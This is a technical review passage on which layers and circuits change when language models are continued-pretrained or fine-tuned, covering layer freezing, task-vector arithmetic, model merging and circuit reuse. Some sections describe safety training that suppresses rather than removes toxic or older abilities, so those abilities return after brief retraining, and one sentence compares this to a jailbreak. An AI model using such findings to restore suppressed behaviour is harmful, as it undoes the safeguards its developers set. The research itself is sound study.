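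The researchers chose which layers to freeze by examining the finished model. They converted each layer's activations into next-word probabilities and found that the probability of the model's eventual answer shifted most in the later layers. When they blanked out part of the prompt's activations, the effect on the output varied most from layer to layer near the input. They concluded that the early layers were better suited to absorbing new material. But a layer's sensitivity to blanked activations doesn't establish how well it can learn, so only the training comparison tests their conclusion.

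### Adapting both ends

LayRA, a layer-selective version of LoRA, trains the early and late layers and freezes the middle ones. This choice is based on a common view of multilingual models, in which the first layers convert a particular language into a shared internal form, the middle layers work mostly on that form, and the last layers convert the result back into a language. If this view is right, learning a new language should mainly require changes to the first and last layers.

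Ahmed (2026), in *Enemray*, applied the recipe to Hassaniya, a variety of Arabic spoken mainly in Mauritania. Starting from the base version of Google's 42-layer Gemma 4 E4B, Ahmed trained rank-16 updates in the first ten layers and the last two on 20.9 million tokens of Hassaniya text, then added a scaled copy of the update to the instruction-tuned version. The resulting model translated from English into Hassaniya better than the other models in the comparison and kept most of its general abilities. However, Ahmed followed the document training with supervised fine-tuning of every layer, so the final scores reflect the whole procedure and are weak evidence for the choice of layers.

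The Gemma-3-4b results support part of the recipe. Freezing some middle layers protected reading, and the late layers accounted for much of the gain in translation. But the middle layers also mattered for translation, since restoring layers 10–15 in the model trained on all the families lowered translation by 3.47 points. According to Ahuja and Blevins, Owodunni and Kumar (2025) studied layer-selective training for adding languages and found no clear advantage for parameter-efficient methods over full fine-tuning.

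Translation fine-tuning, which uses pairs of sentences rather than plain documents, might also alter the shared middle layers. Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, varied the number of languages used in fine-tuning, across 132 translation directions. The models fine-tuned on the most languages translated best, even between languages that the models with fewer languages had trained on directly. This fits the idea of a shared internal representation, but better translation does not show which layers changed.

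### Changing the training objective

The clearest case for early layers comes from *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, which describes continued pretraining of a French encoder on medical text. The model has 22 layers and 150 million parameters. Like other encoders, it reads text in both directions and learns by filling in masked words. One version filled in masked words throughout. The other predicted the next word for 10 billion tokens, then returned to masked words for 1 billion. Across eight medical tasks and nine random seeds, the second version averaged 61.6% and the first 58.9%.

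The researchers used CKA to compare the models with and without the detour. As a control, they trained two masked-word models that differed only in their random seeds, which affected which words were masked and which activations were randomly dropped. The average CKA divergence (1 minus the score) between these two was 49.7%. The models with and without the detour diverged only moderately more, by 56.5%. In layers 0 to 7, though, their divergence was more than nine times as large as the divergence between seeds. The overall difference stayed nearly constant over 8 billion further tokens of masked-word training.

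Freezing layers 0–7 during the next-word phase removed the advantage of the detour, while freezing layers 8–14 did not, which confirmed that the early layers mattered. Both versions saw the same medical text, so the experiment shows where the different training objective had its effect, but not which layers absorbed the medical knowledge. It is also a case in which a change near the input survived later training of a different kind.

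### Top layers in BERT and the order of ordinary pretraining

The older BERT result of Merchant and colleagues fits the expectation that later training changes the top of a network, but their tasks were much narrower than training on a collection of documents. A model that only has to sort sentences into a few classes can often reuse its existing representation of the text and adjust the last layers.

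In ordinary pretraining, every layer starts from random numbers and changes a great deal, so researchers have asked which layers settle first. Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to follow image-recognition networks through training and found that layers near the input reached their final form earlier than those near the output. If large language models develop in the same order, continued pretraining should mostly change the later layers, because the early ones would have little left to learn. But Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) note in *Layer by Layer* that most early work of this kind studied vision networks or fairly shallow models.

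Skean and colleagues tested finished language models of several designs by using each layer's activations as input to 32 text tasks, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network. They suggest that the last layer can become too specialised in the pretraining objective. This agrees with the Gemma-3-4b result, in which changes to the middle layers did the most harm to reading, a test that draws on general understanding.

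Neither finding includes the baseline one would want, which is which layers are still changing near the end of pretraining. If the last billion tokens of an ordinary run mostly changed the late layers, then seeing the same pattern in a model trained on a billion tokens of synthetic documents would not be a sign that the change was superficial. Researchers could use Olmo 3's published stages to compare the relative size of Δ in each layer over a late stretch of pretraining and an equally long stretch of continued pretraining.

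### Why the results disagree

The studies differ so much in what they measured that most of their answers are compatible.

| Experiment | Model size | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | What the researchers measured | Layers that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Blevins | 4 billion | 25 billion | 6 | Loss of reading accuracy | Early-middle, strongest at 10–15 of 34 |
| Ahuja and Blevins | 4 billion | 25 billion | 6 | Gain in translation | Last six or seven of 34 |
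| *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* | 0.6 billion | 262 billion | 440 | Chinese exam scores | First half |
| *A Causal Language Modeling Detour* | 0.15 billion | 11 billion | 73 | Benefit of a different objective | First eight of 22 |

Some of these experiments measure where a model learns, and others measure where it forgets. In Gemma-3-4b the two happened at different depths, so which layers changed most depended on which was measured. Exam scores combine learning and forgetting, so a strategy that freezes half the network can score higher either by learning more or by forgetting less.

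The task also matters. A multiple-choice test requires the model to understand a passage and pick an option, while translation also requires fluent writing in the target language, which relies more on the layers near the output. CKA is another source of disagreement because differences introduced in early layers can reappear in every later layer.

The amount of training may matter more than any of this. Ahuja and Blevins found that their family models, which saw 5 billion tokens each, lost only 0.3 points of reading accuracy on average, while the model that saw 25 billion lost 9.7. The training schedules also differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but the shorter runs caused very little forgetting to trace to particular layers. The safety experiments are far shorter. The main run by Li and colleagues used about 0.005 tokens per parameter, and the charter experiment by Baines and colleagues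 used about 0.002. Ahmed's Hassaniya run, at roughly 0.005, is the only language experiment here of comparable length. Tokens per parameter is a crude measure, but by that measure the experiments in the table are three to five orders of magnitude longer than the safety experiments.

### Where a disposition might sit

Some safety researchers argue that training on documents instils values more deeply than training on example conversations because the two affect different layers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents associating AI assistants with compassion for animals. They write that fine-tuning mostly affects later layers, which they link to behaviour in particular contexts, and has little effect on the earlier layers that represent beliefs. They also cite a finding that behaviours learned through further pretraining generalise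 more reliably.

For both claims they cite Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B to forget ten well-known concepts each, then investigated why the models appeared to have forgotten them. The paper doesn't compare fine-tuning with further pretraining, and it concerns facts, not values.

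The experiment treats each feed-forward network as a memory with two parts:

M = m·W_V, where m = f(W_K·x)

The matrix W_K compares the incoming vector x with a set of stored patterns, and the function f turns the results into coefficients m, one for each pattern. W_V holds a vector for each pattern, and the network's output M is the sum of those vectors weighted by m. Hong and colleagues put pieces of the original model back into the altered one, usually five layers at a time, and measured how far the outputs returned to the original, where 1 means a full return and 0 means no improvement.

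| What they put back | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Stored vectors (W_V), at any depth | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, from about layer 27 | Above 0.4 |
| Coefficients (m), last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Attention outputs and coefficients together | Above 0.9 at best |

This is good evidence that the models had not erased the facts from their stored vectors, but much weaker evidence that fine-tuning changed the later layers. The coefficients are activations, not weights, and they depend on the incoming vector and therefore on every earlier layer. Restoring the old coefficients near the output could hide a change that training made much earlier, as in the two-layer example. A late replacement also restores much of the model's original answer, so high recovery there is unsurprising. Restoring the stored vectors, the only test that replaced weights, made almost no difference at any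 depth. A direct test of the claim would restore W_K and the attention weights layer by layer, as Ahuja and Blevins restored whole layers.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh's results don't settle which layers change most either. They allowed updates to the attention and feed-forward matrices throughout the model, and compared the two kinds of training by scores on questions about animal welfare. Those scores can show that the documents had a larger effect, but not where in the model it occurred.

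The restoration and freezing experiments described here concern languages, exam knowledge, medical text and erased facts. They don't show which layers hold a value or habit added by continued pretraining, or whether that depends on training with documents or example conversations. The charter model of Baines and colleagues would be a good one to study, because it still knew the charter after a fine-tune that removed most of the charter's influence on its choices. Its knowledge of the charter and the charter's influence may depend on different layers. Restoring six layers at a time to their weights from before the charter documents, and scoring recitation and choices separately, would test this without any new training. Doing the same in a model trained on unrelated documents would show how much of any drop in scores came from a mismatch between restored and unrestored layers.

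## Whether the change can be subtracted, scaled or moved to another model

Restoring a few layers to their old weights helps locate a change. Adding or subtracting Δ, here the change in all the weights, tests whether the change can be separated from everything else the model does. If continued pretraining adds something on top of an intact model, adding a fraction of Δ should produce part of the effect, subtracting Δ should remove the effect and little else, and adding Δ to a related model should give it the new ability without damaging its old ones.

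Subtracting all of Δ from the trained model always restores the original, so it can't show how deeply training changed the model. The informative tests are to subtract only part of Δ, to subtract more than all of it, or to add Δ to a model whose weights have also changed in some other way.

### The straight line between two models

Let θ_A and θ_B be all the weights of two models with the same architecture. Linear interpolation mixes them in proportion:

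θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B, with α between 0 and 1

If B is model A after further training, this equals θ_A + αΔ. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how much worse the mixtures are than the two endpoints:

barrier = max_α E(θ(α)) − ½[E(θ_A) + E(θ_B)]

Here E is the error rate, though other researchers use the loss. Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero. Frankle and colleagues counted a barrier of up to 2 percentage points as close enough.

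The formula can mislead when one endpoint is much better than the other. Suppose a base model gets 70% of a specialist exam wrong and its continued-pretrained version gets 30% wrong. Even if the error fell steadily along the line, the formula would subtract the endpoints' average from the highest error and give a barrier of 70 − 50 = 20 points. Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, instead compare each mixture's error with an average of the endpoints' errors weighted in the same proportions, (1 − α)E(θ_A) + αE(θ_B), so a steady fall counts as no barrier.

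Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of image-recognition networks from the same random starting weights, but with the images in different orders. They then mixed the two copies' weights in varying proportions. For all but the smallest network, the error of some mixtures rose to the level of random guessing. If the copies shared an early part of their training before separating (3% for one small network, 20% for a larger one), this rise in error disappeared.

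Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found the same pattern in fine-tuning. Two image networks fine-tuned from one pretrained network had no barrier between them, while two networks trained from random weights had a clear one. On clip-art images, the weights of the fine-tuned pair were 178 units apart, against 822 for the other pair. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned models stay in one "basin", a region of weights where mixtures of good models are also good. This may not always hold for language models. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that on language tasks a pretrained model may lead to any of a small set of basins.

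Models trained separately lack this connection partly because a network can store the same function in many arrangements of its weights. Swapping two units in a feed-forward layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped networks blends unrelated units. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that linear connectivity typically requires either shared early training or rearranging one model's weights to match the other's. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes methods for aligning independently trained models this way.

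A continued-pretrained model shares all of its earlier training with its base, so a low loss barrier between them is expected and is weak evidence about how deep the change goes. A model given the same documents from the first step of training diverges from its control at the start, so subtracting one from the other would mostly give differences unrelated to the documents.

### Task vectors

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) called the weight change that fine-tuning produces a "task vector". They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting a scaled copy of that change from the original model instead lowered the share to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect.

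Toxicity is closer to a disposition than what most of the evidence in this field covers, and training on comments resembles training on documents. But subtracting the fine-tuning change weakened a tendency that GPT-2 already had. It may have worked because the toxic comments strengthened that tendency rather than adding something new on top.

Ilharco and colleagues also added task vectors from eight image-classification tasks to one model. With two vectors, the model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models, and with all eight it kept 91.2%. The researchers suggest that the vectors interfered so little because they were nearly perpendicular to one another. However, two random vectors in a space with 100 million dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.0001, so near-perpendicular vectors are not remarkable in themselves.

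A small example shows how a pair of updates can add cleanly or conflict. Let W be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and write each matrix as its two rows:

- P = [0, 0 ; 1, 0] makes the input (1, 0) give (1, 1).
- Q = [0, 2 ; 0, 0] makes the input (0, 1) give (2, 1).
- R = [0, 0 ; −0.5, −0.5] makes the input (1, 1) give (1, 0).

With W + P + Q, the input (1, 0) gives (1, 1) and (0, 1) gives (2, 1), so both updates work as they did alone. With W + P + R, the input (1, 0) gives (1, 0.5), which is only half of P's change, and (1, 1) gives (1, 1), as if R had never been added. P and R interfere because they respond to overlapping inputs and change the same output number in opposite directions, while P and Q respond to perpendicular inputs.

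### Why small changes add up anyway

In the example, the matrix is the whole model, so the effects of any two updates sum exactly, even when the updates conflict. A transformer applies many matrices in turn with nonlinear steps between them, and there the joint effect can differ from the sum. For a smooth output f and two updates that are not too large,

f(θ + Δ₁ + Δ₂) ≈ f(θ) + (effect of Δ₁ alone) + (effect of Δ₂ alone) + Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂

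where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. Halving both updates roughly halves their separate effects but quarters the interaction term, Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂.

If a model's output is the product of two weights, both equal to 1, raising either weight by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. Raising both by 0.1 raises it by 0.21, so the interaction is 0.01, or 5% of the sum of the separate effects. Raising either weight by 1 raises the output by 1, and raising both by 1 raises it by 3, so the interaction is 1, or 50% of the sum of the separate effects.

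Any smooth network, even one whose parts are thoroughly entangled, therefore looks additive if the updates are small enough. We would see additivity if training had added a separate layer, but also if it had made a small adjustment throughout the whole model.

Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), shows that under standard assumptions a task vector approximates a gradient, the direction in which training first moves the weights. Adding two task vectors would then resemble a training step on both tasks at once. This approximation works when the weights move a short distance and becomes unreliable when they move far.

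Smoothness may not be the whole explanation. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced image-and-text models with linear approximations, in which effects add exactly. The linear versions handled task arithmetic better than the ordinary models, but the approximation did not fully explain the ordinary models' performance. The paper attributes the remainder to "weight disentanglement", meaning that separate directions in the weights control behaviour on separate tasks. That is closer to layering, though the evidence comes from image tasks and not from documents or values.

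### Moving a language update onto a chat model

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, applied this arithmetic to continued pretraining. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They then added a "chat vector", the difference between Meta's Llama 2 chat model and its base:

θ_new = θ_CPT + (θ_chat − θ_base)

Rearranging the terms gives θ_new = θ_chat + (θ_CPT − θ_base). The procedure therefore also moves the Chinese update, unchanged, onto the chat model.

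GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 80 questions from 0 to 10. The combined model scored 7.03, and the Chinese model fine-tuned in the usual way, on about 80,000 Chinese instructions, scored 6.13. The difference was larger on prompts that invited insults, where the combined model gave unsafe answers 13.5% of the time and the fine-tuned one 66.0%.

A more direct comparison is with the chat model trained on the same Chinese documents. On prompts likely to draw toxic text, that model had an average toxicity score of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for the model made by addition. Training the chat model on the Chinese documents probably erodes its careful behaviour, because the documents contain little of it. The update used in the addition was computed on the base model, which had no chat behaviour to erode.

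Adding the chat vector worked less well on Chinese-LLaMA, another continued-pretrained version of Llama 2. The model often replied in English, so Huang and colleagues tried halving the vector.

| Chinese-LLaMA 13B | Answer score | Unsafe replies to insult prompts | Safety prompts answered in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| With full chat vector | 7.07 | 2.5% | 20.9% |
| With half chat vector | 4.61 | 47.5% | 99.9% |
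| Fine-tuned, no chat vector | 7.58 | 5.0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned, with full chat vector | 7.86 | 2.0% | 48.1% |
| Fine-tuned, with half chat vector | 7.89 | 1.5% | 100% |

Without Chinese fine-tuning, neither strength produced a model that was both safe and reliably replied in Chinese. The two updates apparently push the model towards replying in different languages, and the right coefficient varies from model to model. The transfer still works well enough to be useful. *The Construction of Instruction-tuned LLMs for Finance without Instruction Data* (2024) describes the same method for a financial model, and Baines and colleagues transferred the update from their charter documents to an instruction-tuned model.

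### Merging continued-pretrained models

Combining two continued-pretrained models is harder than adding a chat vector, because both updates come from long training. Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, studied three public models that independent groups had trained from Llama-3-8B on finance, mathematics and Japanese, and found that they were further apart in weight space than fine-tuned models usually are.

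Ueda and colleagues first mixed each model with the original Llama, which tests scaling because the result is the base plus a fraction of Δ. Every mixture beat the average of its two parents on 18 financial tasks, and with simple scaling the finance and mathematics mixtures also beat the better parent on average. Merging the finance and mathematics specialists improved performance further, to more than two points above the better parent. Adding the Japanese model lowered overall performance. At each stage, they chose the best-scoring of nine settings, which may exaggerate the gains but cannot explain the decline with the third model.

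They also tried TIES, a merging method that drops the smaller entries of each update, then discards entries whose sign disagrees with the majority. Filtering by sign can't resolve a real conflict between updates. If TIES merged P and R from the earlier example without dropping any small entries, P would work fully, but the input (1, 1) would give (1, 1.5), which is further from R's target of (1, 0) than the original output was.

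Model developers routinely merge checkpoints from a single run, which is much easier. In the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), averaging the last six pretraining checkpoints, about 1.6 billion tokens apart, produced a stronger model than any one of them. The Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium technical report (2026) describes choosing the final model from merges of the last few checkpoints after continued pretraining on 1 trillion tokens. However, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports only small improvements in German from such merges, and the developers kept the unmerged model.

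*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) compares merging methods on 25 checkpoints from one continued-pretraining run. Simple averaging beat TIES and a related method, both designed to control interference between different skills. This fits the idea that neighbouring checkpoints barely conflict, but it doesn't show that the end of a long run remains connected to its beginning.

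### Where the arithmetic fails

Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Task Vector Descent*, tested how far that connection extends. After long fine-tuning of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions, mixtures of the starting and finished models still performed well. They then mixed Qwen2.5 base models with their Qwen2.5-Coder versions, which had been trained further for programming on a pretraining scale. Here they found severe barriers, although each pair shares all of Qwen2.5's original training. Long enough continued pretraining can evidently take a model to a point where adding a fraction of Δ is no longer meaningful.

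Baumann and colleagues continued pretraining the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on ten kinds of text, one after another, and kept only a fraction λ of the weight change Δ after each. Intermediate values of λ often gave better average performance across all ten kinds than keeping the whole change, particularly after long stretches of training on one kind.

Keeping a fraction λ of the change is different from training with a learning rate λ times as large. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the total change over several steps is approximately

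Δ ≈ −ηG + η²K

where G is the sum of the gradients at the starting weights and K collects the corrections that arise because each step changes the gradient at the next. Scaling Δ by λ gives −ληG + λη²K, whereas a smaller learning rate gives −ληG + λ²η²K. The two methods agree on the first term, but scaling keeps more of the second. In these experiments scaling also performed better. The difference vanishes if the scaling happens after every step, because K then has nothing to collect. The success of weight averaging in the Basque runs of Elhady and colleagues would be easier to explain if they had averaged only at intervals.

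Ilharco and colleagues found that raising the learning rate reduced the accuracy of models made by adding task vectors faster than that of the individual fine-tuned models. A task vector that works well alone may therefore combine badly with others.

The content of the training also matters. Lee and colleagues trained LoRA updates for the same task in English and in another language, then tested mixtures of the two in the other language. The two updates were mostly connected on questions about a text's meaning but mostly not on mathematics, though retraining only the early or middle layers of the English update usually repaired this. The mathematics result rests on four combinations of model and language, the only ones in which training in the other language had helped. In two of the four, performance simply rose as the mixture moved towards the other-language update. That is not a barrier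 by the paper's formula, but Lee and colleagues also required the two updates to perform equally well.

The Chinese run of Huang and colleagues used about 0.24 tokens per parameter, while the main runs of Li and colleagues and Baines and colleagues used 0.005 or less. Such short runs probably produce updates small enough to add well whatever their structure, so a successful transplant would be weak evidence about whether the disposition forms a separate layer. A stricter test would subtract the document update after post-training. If the documents had added a separate layer, the resulting model should behave like an assistant that received the same post-training without the document training. Repeating the subtraction with Δ from increasingly long document runs would show the run length at which the two assistants begin to differ.

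## How later training reuses, masks or replaces existing circuits

Weight arithmetic operates on a whole model at once, so it doesn't show what happened to any particular ability. Researchers study that by identifying the parts of the network that produce the ability and comparing them before and after further training.

### Circuits and three possible outcomes

Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head selects earlier positions in the text and copies some of their information forward. A circuit is a set of components, usually attention heads and feed-forward networks, that together carry out a task.

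Researchers usually find circuits by activation patching. Suppose a model reads "The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q. Box F contains the" and predicts "apple". Researchers also run the model on a scrambled prompt with other objects and labels. They then repeat the first run, but replace one component's activations with those from the scrambled run. If the probability of "apple" falls sharply, that component was carrying information the task needs. To test a circuit, they disable everything outside it, for instance by replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output over many prompts. The share of the model's accuracy that remains is the circuit's faithfulness.

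Suppose a model has a circuit that counts how often the letter a occurs in a string, and further training teaches the model to count b instead. The training could reuse the circuit, so that the same components count b. It could leave the circuit running and add a wrapper, a small step that turns the circuit's output into the new answer. Or it could replace the circuit with a new one.

If later training reuses a circuit, the old components still account for most of the performance. If it masks the circuit with a wrapper, deleting the wrapper or retraining briefly restores the old ability. If it replaces the circuit, the model relearns the old task about as slowly as a model that never learned it.

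### Counting letters with a shortcut

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, built the starting model for one experiment with Tracr, a tool that converts a short program directly into transformer weights, so they knew how the model worked. The program counted the letter a. They then fine-tuned the model to count b, and planted a shortcut in some of the training data by fixing the difference between the number of b's and the number of a's.

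Take a difference of 1 and the training string "a c b a b d b", which has two a's and three b's. The original model processes it in three steps:

1. It marks each position that holds an a, giving 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0.
2. It counts the marked positions and gets 2.
3. It outputs 2.

The correct new answer is 3. Training could change step 1 so that the model marks b's. It could also leave steps 1 and 2 alone and add a wrapper in step 3 that adds 1. This is a much smaller change, and it gives the right answer on every string that follows the rule. The string "a a a b c d a" breaks the rule because it has four a's and one b. A model that counts b's would answer 1, while a model with the wrapper would answer 5. Removing the wrapper would give 4, the correct number of a's.

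Jain and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the share of training strings that followed the rule. The table gives accuracy at counting b's on strings that break the rule.

| Training strings that follow the rule | Learning rate 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 27.2% |
| 50% | 100.0% | 95.9% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 0.7% |
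| 90% | 100.0% | 39.3% | 0.7% |
| 100% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |

At the lowest rate, models trained on strings that followed the rule at least half the time learned the shortcut. They scored between 91% and 98% on new strings that followed the rule and almost zero on strings that didn't. At the higher rates, a minority of training strings that broke the rule was enough to make the model count b's properly.

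The models' attention patterns fit this account. When every training string followed the rule, the model kept attending to a's, even at a learning rate of 0.1. Deleting a single weight from a model trained on rule-following strings could raise its accuracy at counting a's by more than 60%. Without the shortcut, a model fine-tuned at 0.01 attended to both letters, and brief retraining at only 0.0001 restored its ability to count a's. The same retraining did not restore this ability in a model fine-tuned at 0.1.

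For a second compiled program, the outcome of fine-tuning depended on the learning rate. The program found the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters in its first block and reading off the fifth place in its last. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to return a letter of a different rank, with no shortcut available. At the smallest learning rate, 0.0001, the model kept the sorter, changed only the reading step, and reached 91% accuracy. Rates of 0.001 and 0.01 damaged the sorter and left accuracy at 29% and 53%. At 0.1 the sorting pattern also disappeared, but accuracy reached 99%, so the model had presumably found another method.

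### The same task in models that learned it

Compiled weights are very unlike trained ones, so Jain and colleagues repeated the counting task with transformers of about 3 million parameters that they trained themselves. The strings came from an artificial grammar, and each began with a few tokens naming the task, such as counting the a's in the last 40 positions. In pretraining, the models learned five kinds of task. The counting questions asked about a, b or c in fixed proportions, which ranged from 99.9% a and 0.1% b in the most lopsided setting to 50% a, 30% b and 20% c in the most even. Fine-tuning then taught the models to count only b, with one more b than a in the rule-following strings.

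When b had been rare in pretraining, the fine-tuned models mostly relied on the shortcut. They learned to count b's only if the learning rate was high enough and some strings broke the shortcut. When b had been common, they learned to count b's even with a strong shortcut, as long as a few strings broke it. Fine-tuning therefore tended to build on the existing ability nearest to the new task. If the models could only count a's, they learned a wrapper around that ability.

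The researchers looked for the wrapper by pruning, which means setting some weights to zero. To choose which, they estimated how much each deletion would reduce the loss L on the original task of counting a's. Setting a weight w to zero changes it by −w, so the loss changes by approximately

ΔL ≈ −w · ∂L/∂w

The best weights to delete are those with the largest w · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss on the old task. In models fine-tuned on the shortcut at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons (rows of a weight matrix) restored the ability to count a's and lowered accuracy on the new task. Because the neurons were chosen using the old task's loss, pruning is itself a brief search for the old behaviour, but so few deletions could hardly have created the ability to count from nothing.

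Probes supported the same conclusion. Jain and colleagues trained one after each of the six blocks, and the probes could usually recover the number of a's about as well as in the original model. Accuracy fell only when b had been rare in pretraining and fine-tuning used the higher of two learning rates, a tenth of the average pretraining rate.

### How quickly the old ability returned

In reverse fine-tuning, the researchers retrained the fine-tuned model on the original task at a lower learning rate than they had used for fine-tuning. For comparison, they took a model that had learned only to count b and trained it to count a.

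- If b had been common in pretraining, counting a returned in 100 to 1,000 steps.
- If b had been rare, it took about 3,000 steps.
- The comparison model needed about 4,500 steps, and reached perfect accuracy only at the larger learning rate.

The models that recovered quickly had been pretrained on both letters. In the rare-b case, where the wrapper was clearest, hidden knowledge reduced the number of steps by only about a third, though the comparison model had the advantage of a higher rate.

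Jain and colleagues also tried to remove the old ability on purpose by training the model to give wrong answers when asked to count a's. The ability came back about as quickly as before, and probes could still read the count. In another test, they gave the counting task three different names in pretraining, then fine-tuned the model to count b's under only one of them. The model could no longer count a's under that name, but it still counted them perfectly under the other two, provided b had been common enough in pretraining. This is a small-scale version of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to do something its safety training was supposed to prevent.

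### The check on short stories

For a more realistic test, they pretrained 91-million-parameter models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with labels for features such as a plot twist. They then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. The simplest method removed every story with a twist from the data. Another also paired stories that had no twist with an instruction to include one, which trained the model to ignore that instruction.

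The researchers then retrained each model on stories with twists, including a control that had never seen a twist in pretraining. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 classifier judged whether the models' new stories contained a twist. The figures for the fine-tuned models come from the runs with the higher learning rate.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
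| Twist stories removed | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Removed, and instruction made misleading | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The first model still wrote twists in 44% of its stories before retraining began, so its head start partly reflects incomplete removal. The second is a fairer comparison because it started at the same level as the control. Nearly all of these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each may come from only 16 stories. If so, the gap after 30 steps is between nine stories and five. The loss on twist stories is firmer evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, it dropped in the fine-tuned models to a level the control never reached. Probes also lost little of their ability to detect twists, especially after fine-tuning at the lower rate.

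Quick recovery of an old ability shows that some of it remains, but doesn't measure how much of the new behaviour fine-tuning taught and how much the model was already capable of. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions to separate the two, but develops them on toy models.

### Circuits in larger language models

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for a circuit in Llama-7B and then checked whether fine-tuned versions of the model still used it. The task was to read what each of seven boxes contains and then say what is in one of them. Random guessing would score 14%.

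The circuit that finds which object is in a box has 72 attention heads in four groups. The first group collects information about the part of the text where the box's label was first mentioned. The second brings this information to the label in the question, and the third moves it to the last word. The fourth uses it to attend to the right object and copy its name. The information passed between the groups is the object's position in the text, not its name.

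Prakash and colleagues then tested three models derived from Llama-7B on the same task. One had been trained on user conversations, and the other two on the same arithmetic problems, using LoRA for one and full updates for the other. In each model, they disabled every head except the original 72, without adjusting the circuit.

| Model | Whole model | Original 72 heads only | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
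| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Fine-tuned on arithmetic, LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| Fine-tuned on arithmetic, full updates | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthens an existing circuit instead of building a different one. The strongest evidence is that the same 72 heads scored higher in the arithmetic models than the full Llama-7B did. Llama-7B also improved when they inserted activations from the fine-tuned circuits, mainly because the fine-tuned heads carried better positional information.

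The faithfulness scores overstate how complete the old circuit is. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points, and the original heads account for only six or seven of those points. A new search for the circuit in the arithmetic models found 175 heads, including all or nearly all of the original ones, so the training reused the old circuit and added about a hundred heads to it. The LoRA model and the full-update model gave nearly the same result, so the rank limit made little difference to which heads the model used, at least for this task.

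### Steering around toxic vectors

Fine-tuning can also leave an ability in place but stop the model from using it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found this in GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained a probe that separated toxic from harmless comments with 94% accuracy, then searched the feed-forward networks for stored vectors (rows of the matrix W_V in Hong and colleagues' memory picture) that pointed in the probe's direction. Many of these vectors made insults and obscenities more likely as the next word.

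Next they trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO). After about 6,000 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, the average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke abuse fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

The toxic vectors hardly changed, and every set of weights in the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. However, the toxic vectors activated less strongly. A stored vector is scaled by a coefficient m = f(x·k), where x is the layer's input, k is the pattern the vector responds to, and f turns negative values into values near zero. If k is (1, 0) and x is (0.5, 2), then x·k is 0.5 and the toxic vector is added to the output. If small changes in earlier layers shift x by (−0.6, 0), then x·k becomes −0.1 and the toxic vector adds almost nothing, even though neither it nor k has changed.

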